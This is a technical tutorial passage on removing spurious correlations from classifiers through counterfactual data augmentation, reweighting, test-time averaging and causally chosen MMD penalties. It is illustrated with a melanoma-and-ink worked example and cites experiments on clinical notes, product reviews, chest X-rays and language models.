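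The combined set has the same counts as the one that realistic label-changing edits produced, so plain training on it also gives the border predictor. This time the editor doesn't have to invent realistic borders, because every copy keeps the border of its original. Each copy also keeps its label, so the share of melanomas stays the same and the model's probabilities need no correction. However, the edits remove only the attribute the developer named. If rulers also tended to appear beside melanomas, the copies would still show them, and the model could still use them.

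### What training on the edits achieves

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, write the training objective as an augmented risk:

R_aug(h) = (1 / NK) × Σ_i Σ_z ℓ(h(x̂_i(z)), y_i)

Here h is the model, ℓ is the loss, N is the number of original examples and K is the number of values Z can take. The term x̂_i(z) is an estimate of what input i would have been with Z = z. If the example already has that value of Z, the estimate is the original input. Each example's label therefore appears once with every value of Z, so Z alone can't predict it.

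With perfect edits and unlimited data, the augmented risk equals the average loss on a distribution where Z is unrelated to Y and takes each value equally often. When the label causes the input, the most accurate classifier on that distribution is the invariant predictor with the lowest worst-case error. In the worked example, this is the border predictor.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the result to problems where the input causes the label. They prove that training on edited data gives the best invariant predictor if the edits change only what Z affects and cover every value of Z, and the association is purely spurious. A developer who can't tell whether ratings cause reviews or reviews cause ratings can use the same edits either way, but the causal direction still determines whether the predictor is robust.

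The blue dye that shows up only on melanomas illustrates the last condition. Removing the dye from a blue lesion adds a colourless copy, but every blue lesion in the combined data is still a melanoma, so the model learns to use the colour. To make the predictor invariant, the developer would have to force the model to give the same output for the blue and colourless versions.

Wang and Veitch call complete, label-preserving augmentation the gold standard, but note that developers can't fully achieve it in practice. Recolouring a bird, for example, may change its correct species label. A network can also memorise a fixed set of edits and fail on other kinds.

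Incomplete edits can still help. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) study regression problems in which a hidden common cause affects both the input and the outcome. They show that an edit which leaves the true outcome unchanged acts like a partial intervention on the input, and that it reduces the bias from the hidden cause if it changes the spurious features. Rotating skin photographs, for example, would not help with the ink, because the ink would still be in the picture.

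A broad choice of Z can also remove useful information. A wildlife camera's location affects incidental details of the background, but it also affects the habitat, which is evidence about the species. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) recommends randomising only the spurious part. For wildlife photographs, its method pastes an animal only onto backgrounds from places where the same species is found.

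### Reweighting as an alternative

A developer can also break the link between Z and Y without editing anything, by giving rare combinations more weight in the training loss. The weight for an example with label y and attribute z is

w = P(Y = y) × P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z).

In the worked example, each inked melanoma and each unmarked benign mole gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. Each unmarked melanoma and each inked benign mole gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 5. The four groups then have a total weight of 250 each, so ink no longer predicts the label.

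Reweighting needs only a record of Z and can't introduce editing errors, but it makes the result depend heavily on 100 of the 1,000 pictures. The usual measure of the effective number of examples is the actual number divided by the mean squared weight. That weight term is 2.78 here, so the 1,000 weighted pictures carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. When both labels and both values of Z are equally common, the effective number is 4a(1 − a)N, where a is the rate at which Z agrees with the label and N is the actual number. At 99% agreement, 1,000 pictures would be equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. At 100%, two of the groups are empty and reweighting is impossible.

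### Estimating what the input would have been

An editor can add ink to a photograph, but nobody knows exactly what a different doctor would have written about the same patient. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that learned this caregiver's style from the notes alone might mistake the patients' high blood pressure for part of that style and add false blood pressure readings to other caregivers' notes.

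Their remedy uses auxiliary data, M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that X(z) ⊥ Z | M, so among patients with the same M, which caregiver wrote the note (Z) is independent of what any given caregiver z would have written (X(z)). Each caregiver must also have seen patients with each value of M. The developer needs M only during training.

One way to apply this is matching. To rewrite a note in caregiver z's style, the developer gives a language model notes that z wrote about patients with similar M, as examples of the style to copy. M includes the label, so the examples come from patients with the same diagnosis, and copying their style is less likely to introduce a different diagnosis into the rewritten note.

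The other way borrows difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to estimate the effects of policies. It relies on each patient having an earlier progress note as well as a final discharge summary. The developer turns each text into a vector of numbers and assumes that

x_i(z) = x_i,pre + ρ(z, m_i),

where x_i,pre is the vector for patient i's earlier note. The term ρ is the change that comes from having caregiver z write the summary, and it is the same for all patients with the same M. To estimate it, the developer finds a similar patient j whose summary z did write, and subtracts j's earlier note from j's summary. If one coordinate goes from 4 to 9 for patient j, the change is 5, and a patient whose earlier note had a 3 would get an estimate of 8.

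The assumption fails if z tends to take over patients who are getting worse in ways that M doesn't record. The estimated change would then include the deterioration as well as the style, so the edit would alter core features. A reader might notice this in a rewritten note but not in an edited vector.

In both cases, the developer can use a statistical test to check whether notes edited into z's style and notes that z actually wrote about patients with the same M could have come from the same distribution. In the worked example, the developer would compare melanomas with added ink to melanomas that a doctor had marked.

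### How much error the edits add

Feder and colleagues also derive a bound on the error of a model trained on imperfect edits. For a given predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ augmented training error + √(log(1/δ) / N) + D + λ.

The left-hand side is the error on data where Z and Y are unrelated. D is the total variation distance between the generated inputs and the true counterfactuals, averaged over the values of Z. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The last term, λ, is the extra error on true counterfactuals from using the best classifier for the generated data instead of the best one for the true data. N counts only original examples, because an edited copy is not a new independent observation.

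The last term matters because D compares inputs without their labels. An editor that shuffled the borders among the pictures it edited would leave the overall mix of pictures unchanged, so D would be zero even though many borders no longer matched the diagnosis. The statistical check has the same weakness unless the developer runs it separately for each label. Nobody can measure λ directly without the true counterfactuals.

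The corresponding bound for reweighting has no editing terms but a larger sampling term:

√(2d × log(1/δ) / N) + w_max × log(1/δ) / N,

where d is the mean squared weight and w_max is the largest weight. (The definition of d printed in the paper has the two distributions the wrong way round and would give 1.64 for the worked example instead of 2.78.) With 1,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the sampling terms come to 5.5 percentage points for editing and 14.4 for reweighting. The bound for editing is therefore lower if D and λ together add less than about 9 points. With 100,000 pictures they would have to add less than 1 point. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller, but they explain why editing is most attractive when data are scarce and the correlation is strong.

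A simulation by Feder and colleagues follows this pattern. Z had eight values, and the faulty edits moved the spurious features only part of the way to their new position. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, edits that went a fifth of the way on average still gave better accuracy than reweighting. As the number of examples rose towards 2,000, reweighting came to give better accuracy than these edits. Edits that went three tenths of the way reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a classifier trained on the core features alone.

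### Editing and reweighting on real text

Feder and colleagues tested the difference-in-differences edits on clinical notes, with the caregiver as Z. They trained PubMedBERT, a language model for biomedical text, on records from one hospital's intensive care units and tested it on notes from other hospitals. In finding the medical conditions in a note, their edits raised precision (the share of the model's findings that were correct) by more than 7 points over plain training, and recall (the share of true conditions that the model found) by more than 8. Reweighting, IRM and group DRO also helped, but less. Naive augmentation, in which a language model wrote more examples, did worse than all of these on the new hospitals, although it was the only method that improved results on the original one.

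Gains were smaller in the task of finding demographic details left in anonymised notes. On notes from outside the original hospital, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 with plain training, 66.5 with naive augmentation, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with the causal edits. Hospitals also differ in other ways, such as their patients and record systems, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing caregiver style.

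The restaurant-review experiment is more controlled. The task was to predict whether a review gave a good rating, and Z was whether the review mentioned the food. The researchers selected reviews so that Z and the rating had a correlation of 0.72 in the training data but not in the test data. For the causal edits, they matched reviews with different values of Z on their food and overall ratings, then asked GPT-4 to rewrite each review in the style of a match.

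| Method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, added spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewrites matched on ratings, ignoring Z | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Causal augmentation | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Naive augmentation lowered accuracy in both columns. It used GPT-4 to rewrite each review in the style of another chosen at random, which might express a different opinion, so some rewrites probably no longer fitted their labels. Causal augmentation lowered accuracy by 1 point without added correlation and raised it by 11 points with it. Part of its lead over the other rewriting methods may come from its larger number of rewrites, 2,537 compared with about 1,000 for each of the others.

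### Edits that leave Z in place

An editor can fail to change Z at all. If this happens to a share e of the edits in the worked example, ink agrees with the label in 10% of the successful copies and 90% of the failed ones. Together with the originals, agreement in the pooled data is

½ × 0.9 + ½ × [0.1(1 − e) + 0.9e] = 0.5 + 0.4e.

The method tolerates many failures if they are random. With a quarter of the edits failing, agreement is 60%, and a lesion with an irregular border has an 86% chance of melanoma with ink and 73% without. The model's confidence still depends on the ink, but its predicted labels follow the border until the failure rate e exceeds 75%, which pushes agreement above 80%.

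Systematic failures are more dangerous. Suppose one inked lesion in ten has a thick ring that the editor always fails to remove, and the editor adds only thin rings. Then only 5% of all edits fail, but 90% of the pictures with thick rings still show melanomas. The model can learn to treat a thick ring as evidence of melanoma strong enough to outweigh a smooth border. A developer should therefore check which edits fail as well as how many.

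When the bias is extreme, an editor trained on the biased data may have few examples to learn from. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* reports experiments on chest X-rays in which the researchers made sex spuriously correlated with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained image generators on these data and used them to edit images so that the sexes were balanced. When 95% of the examples followed the spurious pattern, the edits raised the AUC of an effusion classifier from 81.8 to between 82.6 and 84.3, depending on the generator. Without a spurious correlation or any edits, the AUC was 91.4. When every example followed the pattern, it was 50.3 without edits and 52.7 with edits from a generator that used a causal graph, barely better than chance. An editor can add combinations missing from the data only if it has learned what Z looks like from some other source.

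### Edits that change too much

The same X-ray experiments include edits that altered a core feature. The researchers changed the apparent size of the lungs, which in their causal graph should not affect whether the patient has an effusion. Yet a separate classifier predicted a flipped effusion status in about 31% of the images from the causal generator and 32% of those from a generator that held the other variables fixed. The classifier may have relied on lung size, so the true rate could be lower. If the classifier's predictions are correct, a developer who kept the original labels would mislabel almost a third of the edited images.

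Such errors can also make a model depend on Z in a new way. Suppose the editor always reverses the ink correctly but also changes the border in 30% of the copies, from irregular to smooth or the reverse. Among pictures with irregular borders in the combined set, 68% of those with ink are melanomas, compared with 75% of those without, so ink has become weak evidence against melanoma. This happens because most inked melanomas are originals with reliable borders, while most inked benign moles are copies with less reliable ones.

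Generators often change attributes other than the one being edited. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that a standard method for editing the medical finding in a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. Steering groups of attributes separately reduced these shifts. A causal graph can also help, but a wrong one does harm. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* reversed the arrows of a graph for artificial images of digits, and the causal generator then did as badly in each test as the worse of the two simpler generators.

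Editing text can also introduce unintended changes. *RATE* (2024) describes a language model that was supposed to rewrite questions but often answered them. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the model produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Such edits leave traces that distinguish copies from originals. To reduce the effect of these traces when measuring how much an attribute matters, *RATE* compares rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, so that the model has edited both versions. A developer could apply the same idea to training data by replacing each original with a version edited to another value of Z and back.

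### Editors that guess the likeliest context

Even a careful editor may miss some counterfactual versions of an input. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider product reviews where the label is helpfulness and Z is the reviewer's opinion of the product. Nine-tenths of reviewers write in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The other tenth are sarcastic, and write in a positive tone if they dislike the product and a neutral tone if they like it.

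A positive review could have been written by a straightforward person who liked the product or a sarcastic person who disliked it. The straightforward person's other version would be negative, and the sarcastic person's would be neutral. An editor will naturally assume the author was straightforward and write the negative version. Counterfactual invariance requires the same prediction for all three tones, but the edit links only the positive and negative versions, so the model can still treat a neutral review differently.

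Mouli and colleagues prove that an editor who always guesses the likeliest context imposes a requirement no stronger than counterfactual invariance, and in general a weaker one. The problem in their review example arises only because the training data contains no neutral reviews. With them, an editor would recognise a sarcastic fan and write a positive version, which would supply the missing link. Mouli and colleagues recommend sampling from all the plausible contexts, for instance by telling a human editor which kind of reviewer to imagine.

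### Averaging over edits at prediction time

A developer who can't retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. Matton and colleagues call this counterfactual test-time augmentation. For each new input, an editor makes one version for every value of Z, the model gives a probability for each version, and the developer takes a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ_z w_z(x) × M(τ(x, z)),

where τ(x, z) is the version of x with Z = z, M is the model's predicted probability that Y = 1, and the weights add up to 1. The original value of Z doesn't affect the set of versions. With a perfect editor, the average is therefore invariant as long as the weights depend only on the core part of the input.

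The best weights are the training frequencies of Z given the core part, w_z(x) = P_train(Z = z | X_core). If the model fits its training data well, its output for the version with Z = z is P_train(Y = 1 | X_core, Z = z). By the law of total probability, averaging these outputs with these weights gives P_train(Y = 1 | X_core). When the label causes the input and only the link between Z and Y changes, this average is the best invariant predictor.

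In the worked example, the model gives a lesion with an irregular border a melanoma probability of 0.973 with ink and 0.308 without. Weighting these equally gives 0.64. But 370 of the 500 training pictures with irregular borders have ink, so the best weights are 0.74 with ink and 0.26 without, which give the correct 0.80. For a smooth border, the probabilities are 0.692 with ink and 0.027 without. Equal weights give 0.36, and the best weights, 0.26 with ink and 0.74 without, give 0.20. Equal weights lead to the right label in both cases but understate the model's confidence.

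Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always preserve the ranking of inputs. If Z and the core part are independent given the label,

log-odds of M(τ(x, z)) = log-odds of the best invariant predictor + log [P(Z = z | Y = 1) / P(Z = z | Y = 0)].

Changing Z therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. In the worked example, ink multiplies the odds by 9 and its absence divides them by 9. Every term in the average increases with the best invariant predictor's probability, so the average does too. The AUC is therefore the same for any fixed weights.

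Painting out the ink in every picture and running the model once would put all the weight on "no ink". The model would then rank the lesions correctly but, at the usual threshold of 50%, call them all benign. It would give lesions with irregular borders a 31% chance of melanoma and the others 3%. Removing the ink lowers the predicted chance of melanoma because, in the training data, the absence of ink was itself evidence that a lesion was benign.

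### Choosing the weights without training data

The best weights depend on the training distribution, which the user of a finished model usually can't see. Matton and colleagues propose estimating the weights from the probability that a language model assigns to each edited text. If the model learned that nurses in its training data were mostly women, it should assign a higher probability to a nurse's biography that says "she" than to the same text with "he". Each version's weight is its probability divided by the total for all versions.

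This works under two assumptions. The model's text probabilities must match the distribution that produced its training data, and the edited versions must be equally natural in every respect except Z. A longer or clumsier version would get too little weight for reasons unrelated to Z. Three tests on unlabelled inputs look for signs that estimated weights are unnecessary or unreliable:

1. Measure how much changing Z shifts the model's log-odds on average. If the largest shift between two values is below 0.5, use equal weights, because the choice makes little difference.
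2. Find the median weight on each value of Z. If one exceeds 0.8, use equal weights, because the editor or the language model may be favouring that value. The same check applies to the two values with the largest shift.
3. Check whether the value of Z that raises the prediction gets more weight on inputs that already look more like Y = 1. If the rank correlation is below 0.5, use equal weights, because the text probabilities and the predictions seem to reflect different training data.

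The worked example would pass all three tests. Adding ink shifts the log-odds by 4.4, the weights never exceed 0.74, and ink gets more weight on lesions with irregular borders. The thresholds favour equal weights because rejecting good estimates affects only the model's confidence, while accepting bad ones can also damage the ranking. Matton and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running the tests.

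### Results with language models

The experiments used six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and Z was a sentence in which the user called the solution correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. In the other, the model decided whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and Z was the person's gender. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data with a strong spurious correlation between Z and the correct answer, and reversed the correlation in the test data. For example, 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men, compared with 5% in the test data.

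Each model was fine-tuned in two ways, to predict the whole text or only the answer. The table shows the average AUC on the test data.

| Method | Maths, whole text | Maths, answer only | Occupation, whole text | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
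| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data, no editing | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

Without editing, the models ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Estimated weights did better than equal weights after fine-tuning on the whole text, but worse after fine-tuning on the answer alone. The theory predicts this because only fine-tuning on the whole text teaches a model the distribution of the inputs. In most cases, the tests identified the better option without information about how the researchers had trained each model.

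The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On the maths task, these models had an AUC of 0.113, largely because they tended to agree with the user, whose stated opinions in this test were almost always wrong. Averaging with equal weights raised the AUC to 0.609. For occupations, where the original models relied less on Z, it rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

Accuracy on the maths task was much worse than AUC. With equal weights, the fine-tuned models judged only about 52% of the solutions correctly, when half the solutions were correct. This is probably because "unsure" accompanied 47.5% of correct solutions and 2.5% of incorrect ones in the training data, as did the sentence calling the solution correct. Two of the three versions therefore push the model towards "correct". By the log-odds formula, a solution with a 20% chance of being correct would get an average predicted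 probability of about 56% across the three versions. Estimated weights raised accuracy to 62% after fine-tuning on the whole text. After fine-tuning on the answer alone, the best averaging method reached 53%, compared with 72% for models trained on balanced data.

Averaging lowers AUC if the spurious correlation persists. Without editing, the models fine-tuned on the whole text had an AUC of 0.961 for maths and 0.988 for occupations on test data that matched the training data. Averaging with weights chosen using the tests reduced these to 0.725 and 0.921. If the correlation will either stay the same or reverse completely, editing gives a higher AUC on average when the chance of a reversal is above about 26% for maths and 9% for occupations.

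The editing was unusually reliable. For maths, a program replaced one sentence. For biographies, Claude Opus made the edits, Claude Sonnet judged them, and a program checked for leftover gender markers and large changes in length. The researchers also restricted the paralegal test biographies to ones the editor could handle, so the results are little evidence of what happens when editing fails.

Failed edits reduce accuracy more at prediction time than in training. If an editor fails to change the ink on a lesion, both versions of the picture are identical, so the averaged prediction is the original model's, which follows the ink. If a random quarter of edits failed, the averaged predictor's accuracy at the clinic where ink agrees with the label 10% of the time would be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 10% = 62.5%. A model trained on edits with the same failure rate would still get 80% there, because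 its predicted labels follow the border on every picture.

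## Penalties derived from the causal graph

Editing requires a tool that can change Z without changing anything else, and such a tool may not exist for attributes like a writer's mood. If the training data record Z, a developer can instead add a causal penalty to the training loss. The penalty compares the model's outputs on different examples, such as lesions with ink and lesions without it, so it needs no counterfactual examples. However, the two groups may also differ in ways that should affect the prediction, and the causal graph determines which differences the penalty should allow.

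### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Counterfactual invariance compares two versions of the same input, and ordinary data contain only one of them. But Veitch and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3.2) that invariance has consequences a developer can check without the missing version. If f is counterfactually invariant, then:

- f(X) ⊥ Z | Y if the label causes the input.
- f(X) ⊥ Z if the input causes the label, and the association between Z and Y involves confounding but no selection.
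- f(X) ⊥ Z | Y if the input causes the label, and the association is purely spurious and involves selection but no confounding.

The worked example is anti-causal, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y applies. Among melanomas, an invariant model's outputs must have the same distribution with and without ink, and the same must hold among benign moles.

These conditions come from tracing paths in the graph. An invariant predictor depends only on the core part of the input, so its output is independent of anything the core part is independent of. Two variables can be associated only if an open path connects them. Conditioning on a common cause or an intermediate step closes the path through it, while a path through a collider stays closed until one conditions on the collider.

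Suppose the hospital affects both the diagnosis and the use of ink. The path between border and ink is then

border ← diagnosis ← hospital → ink.

The diagnosis is an intermediate step on this path, so conditioning on the diagnosis closes the path. Any path through the shared part of the input is also closed, because the diagnosis and the ink both affect that part, making it a collider. The border is therefore independent of the ink given the diagnosis.

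If dermatologists label the lesions from photographs, the first arrow reverses:

border → label ← hospital → ink.

The label is now a collider, so border and ink are independent, but conditioning on the label makes them dependent. Under selection, the dataset contains only images that the curator kept, and both label and ink influenced that choice. This opens the path border → label → kept ← ink, and conditioning on the label closes it. When confounding and selection are both present, neither independence has to hold, and the theorem doesn't supply a penalty.

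The same conditions are well known in fairness research. If Z is a protected attribute, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of predictions in every group. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds, which requires this only among people with the same label. The two usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies one or the other depending on the causal structure, but they leave open whether causal structure should settle the ethical question.

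### The two penalties and the training loop

Let Q(z) be the distribution of the model's outputs on examples where Z has the value z, and let Q(z, y) be their distribution on examples that also have the label y. For binary Z and Y, the penalties are

marginal penalty = MMD(Q(0), Q(1))

conditional penalty = MMD(Q(0, 0), Q(1, 0)) + MMD(Q(0, 1), Q(1, 1)).

The MMD between two sets of outputs is the largest gap between their averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. Comparing the plain averages would miss a difference in spread, but a rich enough family detects every difference. Developers usually define the family through a kernel k, which scores how similar two outputs are. The squared distance is then

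MMD² = average k within set 0 + average k within set 1 − 2 × average k between the sets.

A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If both sets have the same distribution, outputs are on average as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Use the causal graph to choose the penalty.
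2. Draw a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data, and compute the model's outputs.
3. Divide the outputs by Z for the marginal penalty, or by Z and Y for the conditional one, and estimate each MMD.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the average loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new minibatches.

The model needs Z only during training. Other measures of dependence can replace the MMD, since the causal graph determines the independence condition but not how to measure violations of it.

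### What the wrong penalty does

The table shows how often the border and ink predictors output "melanoma" in the worked example.

| Lesions compared | Border predictor, with ink | Border predictor, without ink | Ink predictor, with ink | Ink predictor, without ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| Melanomas | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Benign moles | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

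The conditional penalty is correctly zero for the border predictor and large for the ink predictor. But the marginal penalty is positive even for the border predictor. Inked lesions in this dataset are more often melanomas, so a good predictor that ignores ink still gives them higher scores on average.

Suppose the border predictor outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the kernel gives these two values a similarity of 0.5. The squared marginal MMD is then 0.23. A model that outputs 0.5 for every lesion has zero penalty but a cross-entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the border predictor. If λ is above about 0.84, the constant model has the lower total loss.

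A model can also satisfy the marginal condition by using ink to compensate. For example, it could label every lesion with an irregular border as melanoma, along with 240 of the 370 unmarked lesions with smooth borders. It would then label 370 inked lesions and 370 unmarked lesions as melanoma. Its accuracy would be 57%, the best that any predictor based on border and ink can achieve under the marginal condition. Adding ink to an unmarked lesion with a smooth border would often change the model's label from melanoma to benign, so the penalty would have created a new dependence on Z.

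The conditional penalty is just as unsuitable when the input causes the label and the association comes from confounding. Suppose half of the lesions at each of two clinics have irregular borders. One clinic inks every lesion, and its dermatologists label 90% of irregular and 50% of smooth lesions as melanoma. The other uses no ink, and its stricter dermatologists label 50% of irregular and 10% of smooth lesions as melanoma. Border and ink are unrelated, so the marginal penalty for the border predictor is zero. But among lesions labelled melanoma, 64% have irregular borders at the first clinic and 83% at the second, so the conditional penalty is positive.

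Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence condition is valid for all the common causal structures, so a method with one fixed penalty must fail on some datasets. They tested this on photographs of toys, with the toy's category as the label and the lighting as Z. The category affected the lighting, and each source of training data contained different toys, so the correct condition holds both category and source fixed.

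| Condition that the penalty enforces | Accuracy on a new source |
|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 65.5% |
| Outputs independent of lighting | 72.7% |
| Independent given the source | 76.2% |
| Independent given the category | 79.7% |
| Independent given both | 85.4% |

Even incorrect penalties did better than plain training. But Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on data that resembled the test data, which helps a developer avoid harmful values of the penalty strength λ. As λ grew, accuracy with an incorrect penalty fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct penalty was much less sensitive to λ.

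Data from several sources can sometimes reveal which condition holds. Kaur and colleagues give tests that distinguish the cases if, among other conditions, the core features have the same distribution in every source. In general, though, they say that someone has to supply the causal knowledge. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes statistical measures to detect which invariances hold, but the proof that they work depends on the paper's model of the data.

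### Tests on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on Amazon reviews using BERT. They began with an artificial Z so they could make exact counterfactual examples. For each review they chose Z at random and marked the words "the" and "a" accordingly, for example changing "the" to "thexxxxx". The label was the review score, and they selected reviews so that Z agreed with it 30% of the time. Reviewers write text to explain a score, so this task is anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one.

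Reversing Z in the test reviews changed 1.4% of predicted labels for the best model trained with the conditional penalty, and 2.8% for the best model trained with the marginal penalty. The marginal penalty could also reduce the flip rate, but some of the models it made stable had very low accuracy on ordinary test reviews.

The next tests used a more natural Z, the reviewer's star rating (low or high), as a proxy for sentiment. The model predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag in the anti-causal task and whether readers had found the review helpful in the causal task. The stress test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa.

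In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the anti-causal task, predictions were more sensitive with the marginal penalty than with no penalty, perhaps because of the kind of compensation described above. The swaps in that task shifted every model's predicted probabilities by only about 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Because adjective swaps are only partial counterfactuals, these results may understate the models' dependence on sentiment.

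To measure accuracy under shift, the researchers trained models on data where sentiment agreed with the label 30% of the time, then tested them on data where the agreement rose in steps to 80%. Accuracy with plain training fell steadily as agreement rose, and in the causal task it was worse than chance at 80%. Models with a low value of the matching penalty did better on the shifted data but somewhat worse on data like the training data, where plain training could still use the shortcut.

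The causal result comes from an artificial distribution shift. To control the association, the researchers required a different number of votes for a positive review to count as helpful than for a negative one, and they changed these thresholds between test sets. The shift therefore changed how the label was defined but not how readers had voted.

MNLI, the language-inference dataset, tests the penalties on an association that the researchers didn't create. Negation words again tend to mark contradictions, and the task is anti-causal because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. When Z was the presence of a negation word, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and Z where the model did worst, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty gave no improvement over plain training.

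### Small batches

The conditional penalty divides each minibatch into four parts, some of which may be tiny. In the worked example, unmarked melanomas and inked benign moles each make up 5% of the data. A batch of 16 images has a 69% chance of lacking at least one of these combinations, which leaves part of the penalty undefined. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which would contain about 51 of each, but batches that big are often not feasible with large models and images.

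Makar and colleagues avoid the split by first reweighting the data to remove the association between Z and the label. In the worked example, half of the lesions with ink then have irregular borders after weighting, as do half of those without ink. The marginal penalty for the border predictor is now zero, so it is the right penalty for this anti-causal problem. It compares only two sets of outputs, each containing both labels. The rare images carry large weights, so the estimate is still somewhat noisy.

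In their experiments with pictures of birds, this combination was far more accurate than the conditional penalty with batches of 16. The conditional penalty's AUC also varied more between runs at every batch size they tried.

When Y or Z can take many values, splitting the batch is impossible. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, do the conditioning before training. The developer estimates the expected value of Z for each label and subtracts it from Z. In the worked example, the expected value of Z is 0.9 for melanomas and 0.1 for benign moles. An inked melanoma gets a remainder of 0.1 and an unmarked one −0.9, while an inked benign mole gets 0.9 and an unmarked one −0.1.

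The penalty measures any association between these remainders and the model's internal representation. For the border predictor, the remainders of the lesions it labels as melanoma add up to

360 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0.

For the ink predictor, they add up to 450 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 = 90. The full method applies kernels to the representation, Z and Y to also detect non-linear dependence. Pogodin and colleagues prove that with suitable kernels their measure is zero exactly when the representation is independent of Z given Y. The developer estimates the expected values once, from a separate sample, so the size of the minibatch doesn't affect them. An older alternative needs three times as many regressions and has to repeat two of them on every minibatch.

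Noise also helps explain why a strong penalty can produce a constant predictor. The estimate of MMD² that Makar and colleagues use can't be negative, so sampling noise makes it positive on average even for a perfectly invariant model. For a constant model it is exactly zero. The border predictor's cross-entropy is 0.19 lower than the constant's, but if noise adds 0.01 on average to its penalty, any λ above about 19 outweighs that advantage. Veitch and colleagues obtained their constant classifier with their strongest conditional penalty on MNLI.

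### Can a penalty reduce the amount of data needed?

Makar and colleagues argue that the penalty can help even when the training data contain no shortcut. Their analysis covers linear models, which multiply the input x by a vector of weights w and turn the result into a probability. Let Δ be the difference between the average input when Z = 0 and when Z = 1. If the MMD is at most τ, the component of w along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ.

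When Z and Y are unrelated, the best invariant predictor has no weight along Δ. The penalty therefore removes only inferior predictors from consideration, and a smaller set of candidates has less scope to fit noise. Rademacher complexity measures this scope by how well a set of predictors can fit random labels. For n examples, its upper bounds are

A × √(B_rest² + B_Z²) / √n without the penalty, and

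(A × B_rest + τ × B_Z / ‖Δ‖) / √n with it,

where A is a limit on the size of w, B_Z is the largest size of an input along Δ, and B_rest is its largest size in all other directions. If B_rest is 3, B_Z is 4 and τ is 0, the bounds are 5A/√n and 3A/√n. Without the penalty, matching the lower bound would take (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many examples.

These are upper bounds for linear models, so they suggest when the penalty might reduce the data needed, but not by how much in a neural network. The reduction should be largest when Z has a large, consistent effect on the input, as the background of a photograph may.

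The bird experiments partly support this. Waterbirds is a set of artificial pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. When the background in training was unrelated to the bird, networks with the marginal penalty did better than the alternatives, both on pictures like those in training and after a shift. But the researchers built these pictures from 500 backgrounds chosen because water and land were easy to tell apart. With the full range of backgrounds, no method was clearly best.

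When the background matched the bird in 90% of the training pictures, reweighting plus the marginal penalty did best, especially on the test data that differed most from the training data. A strict marginal penalty without reweighting made the model fairly robust, but it performed poorly.

Makar and colleagues also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table gives the average AUC over five runs.

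| Method | Sex and pneumonia unrelated in test data | Same association as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal penalty, no reweighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

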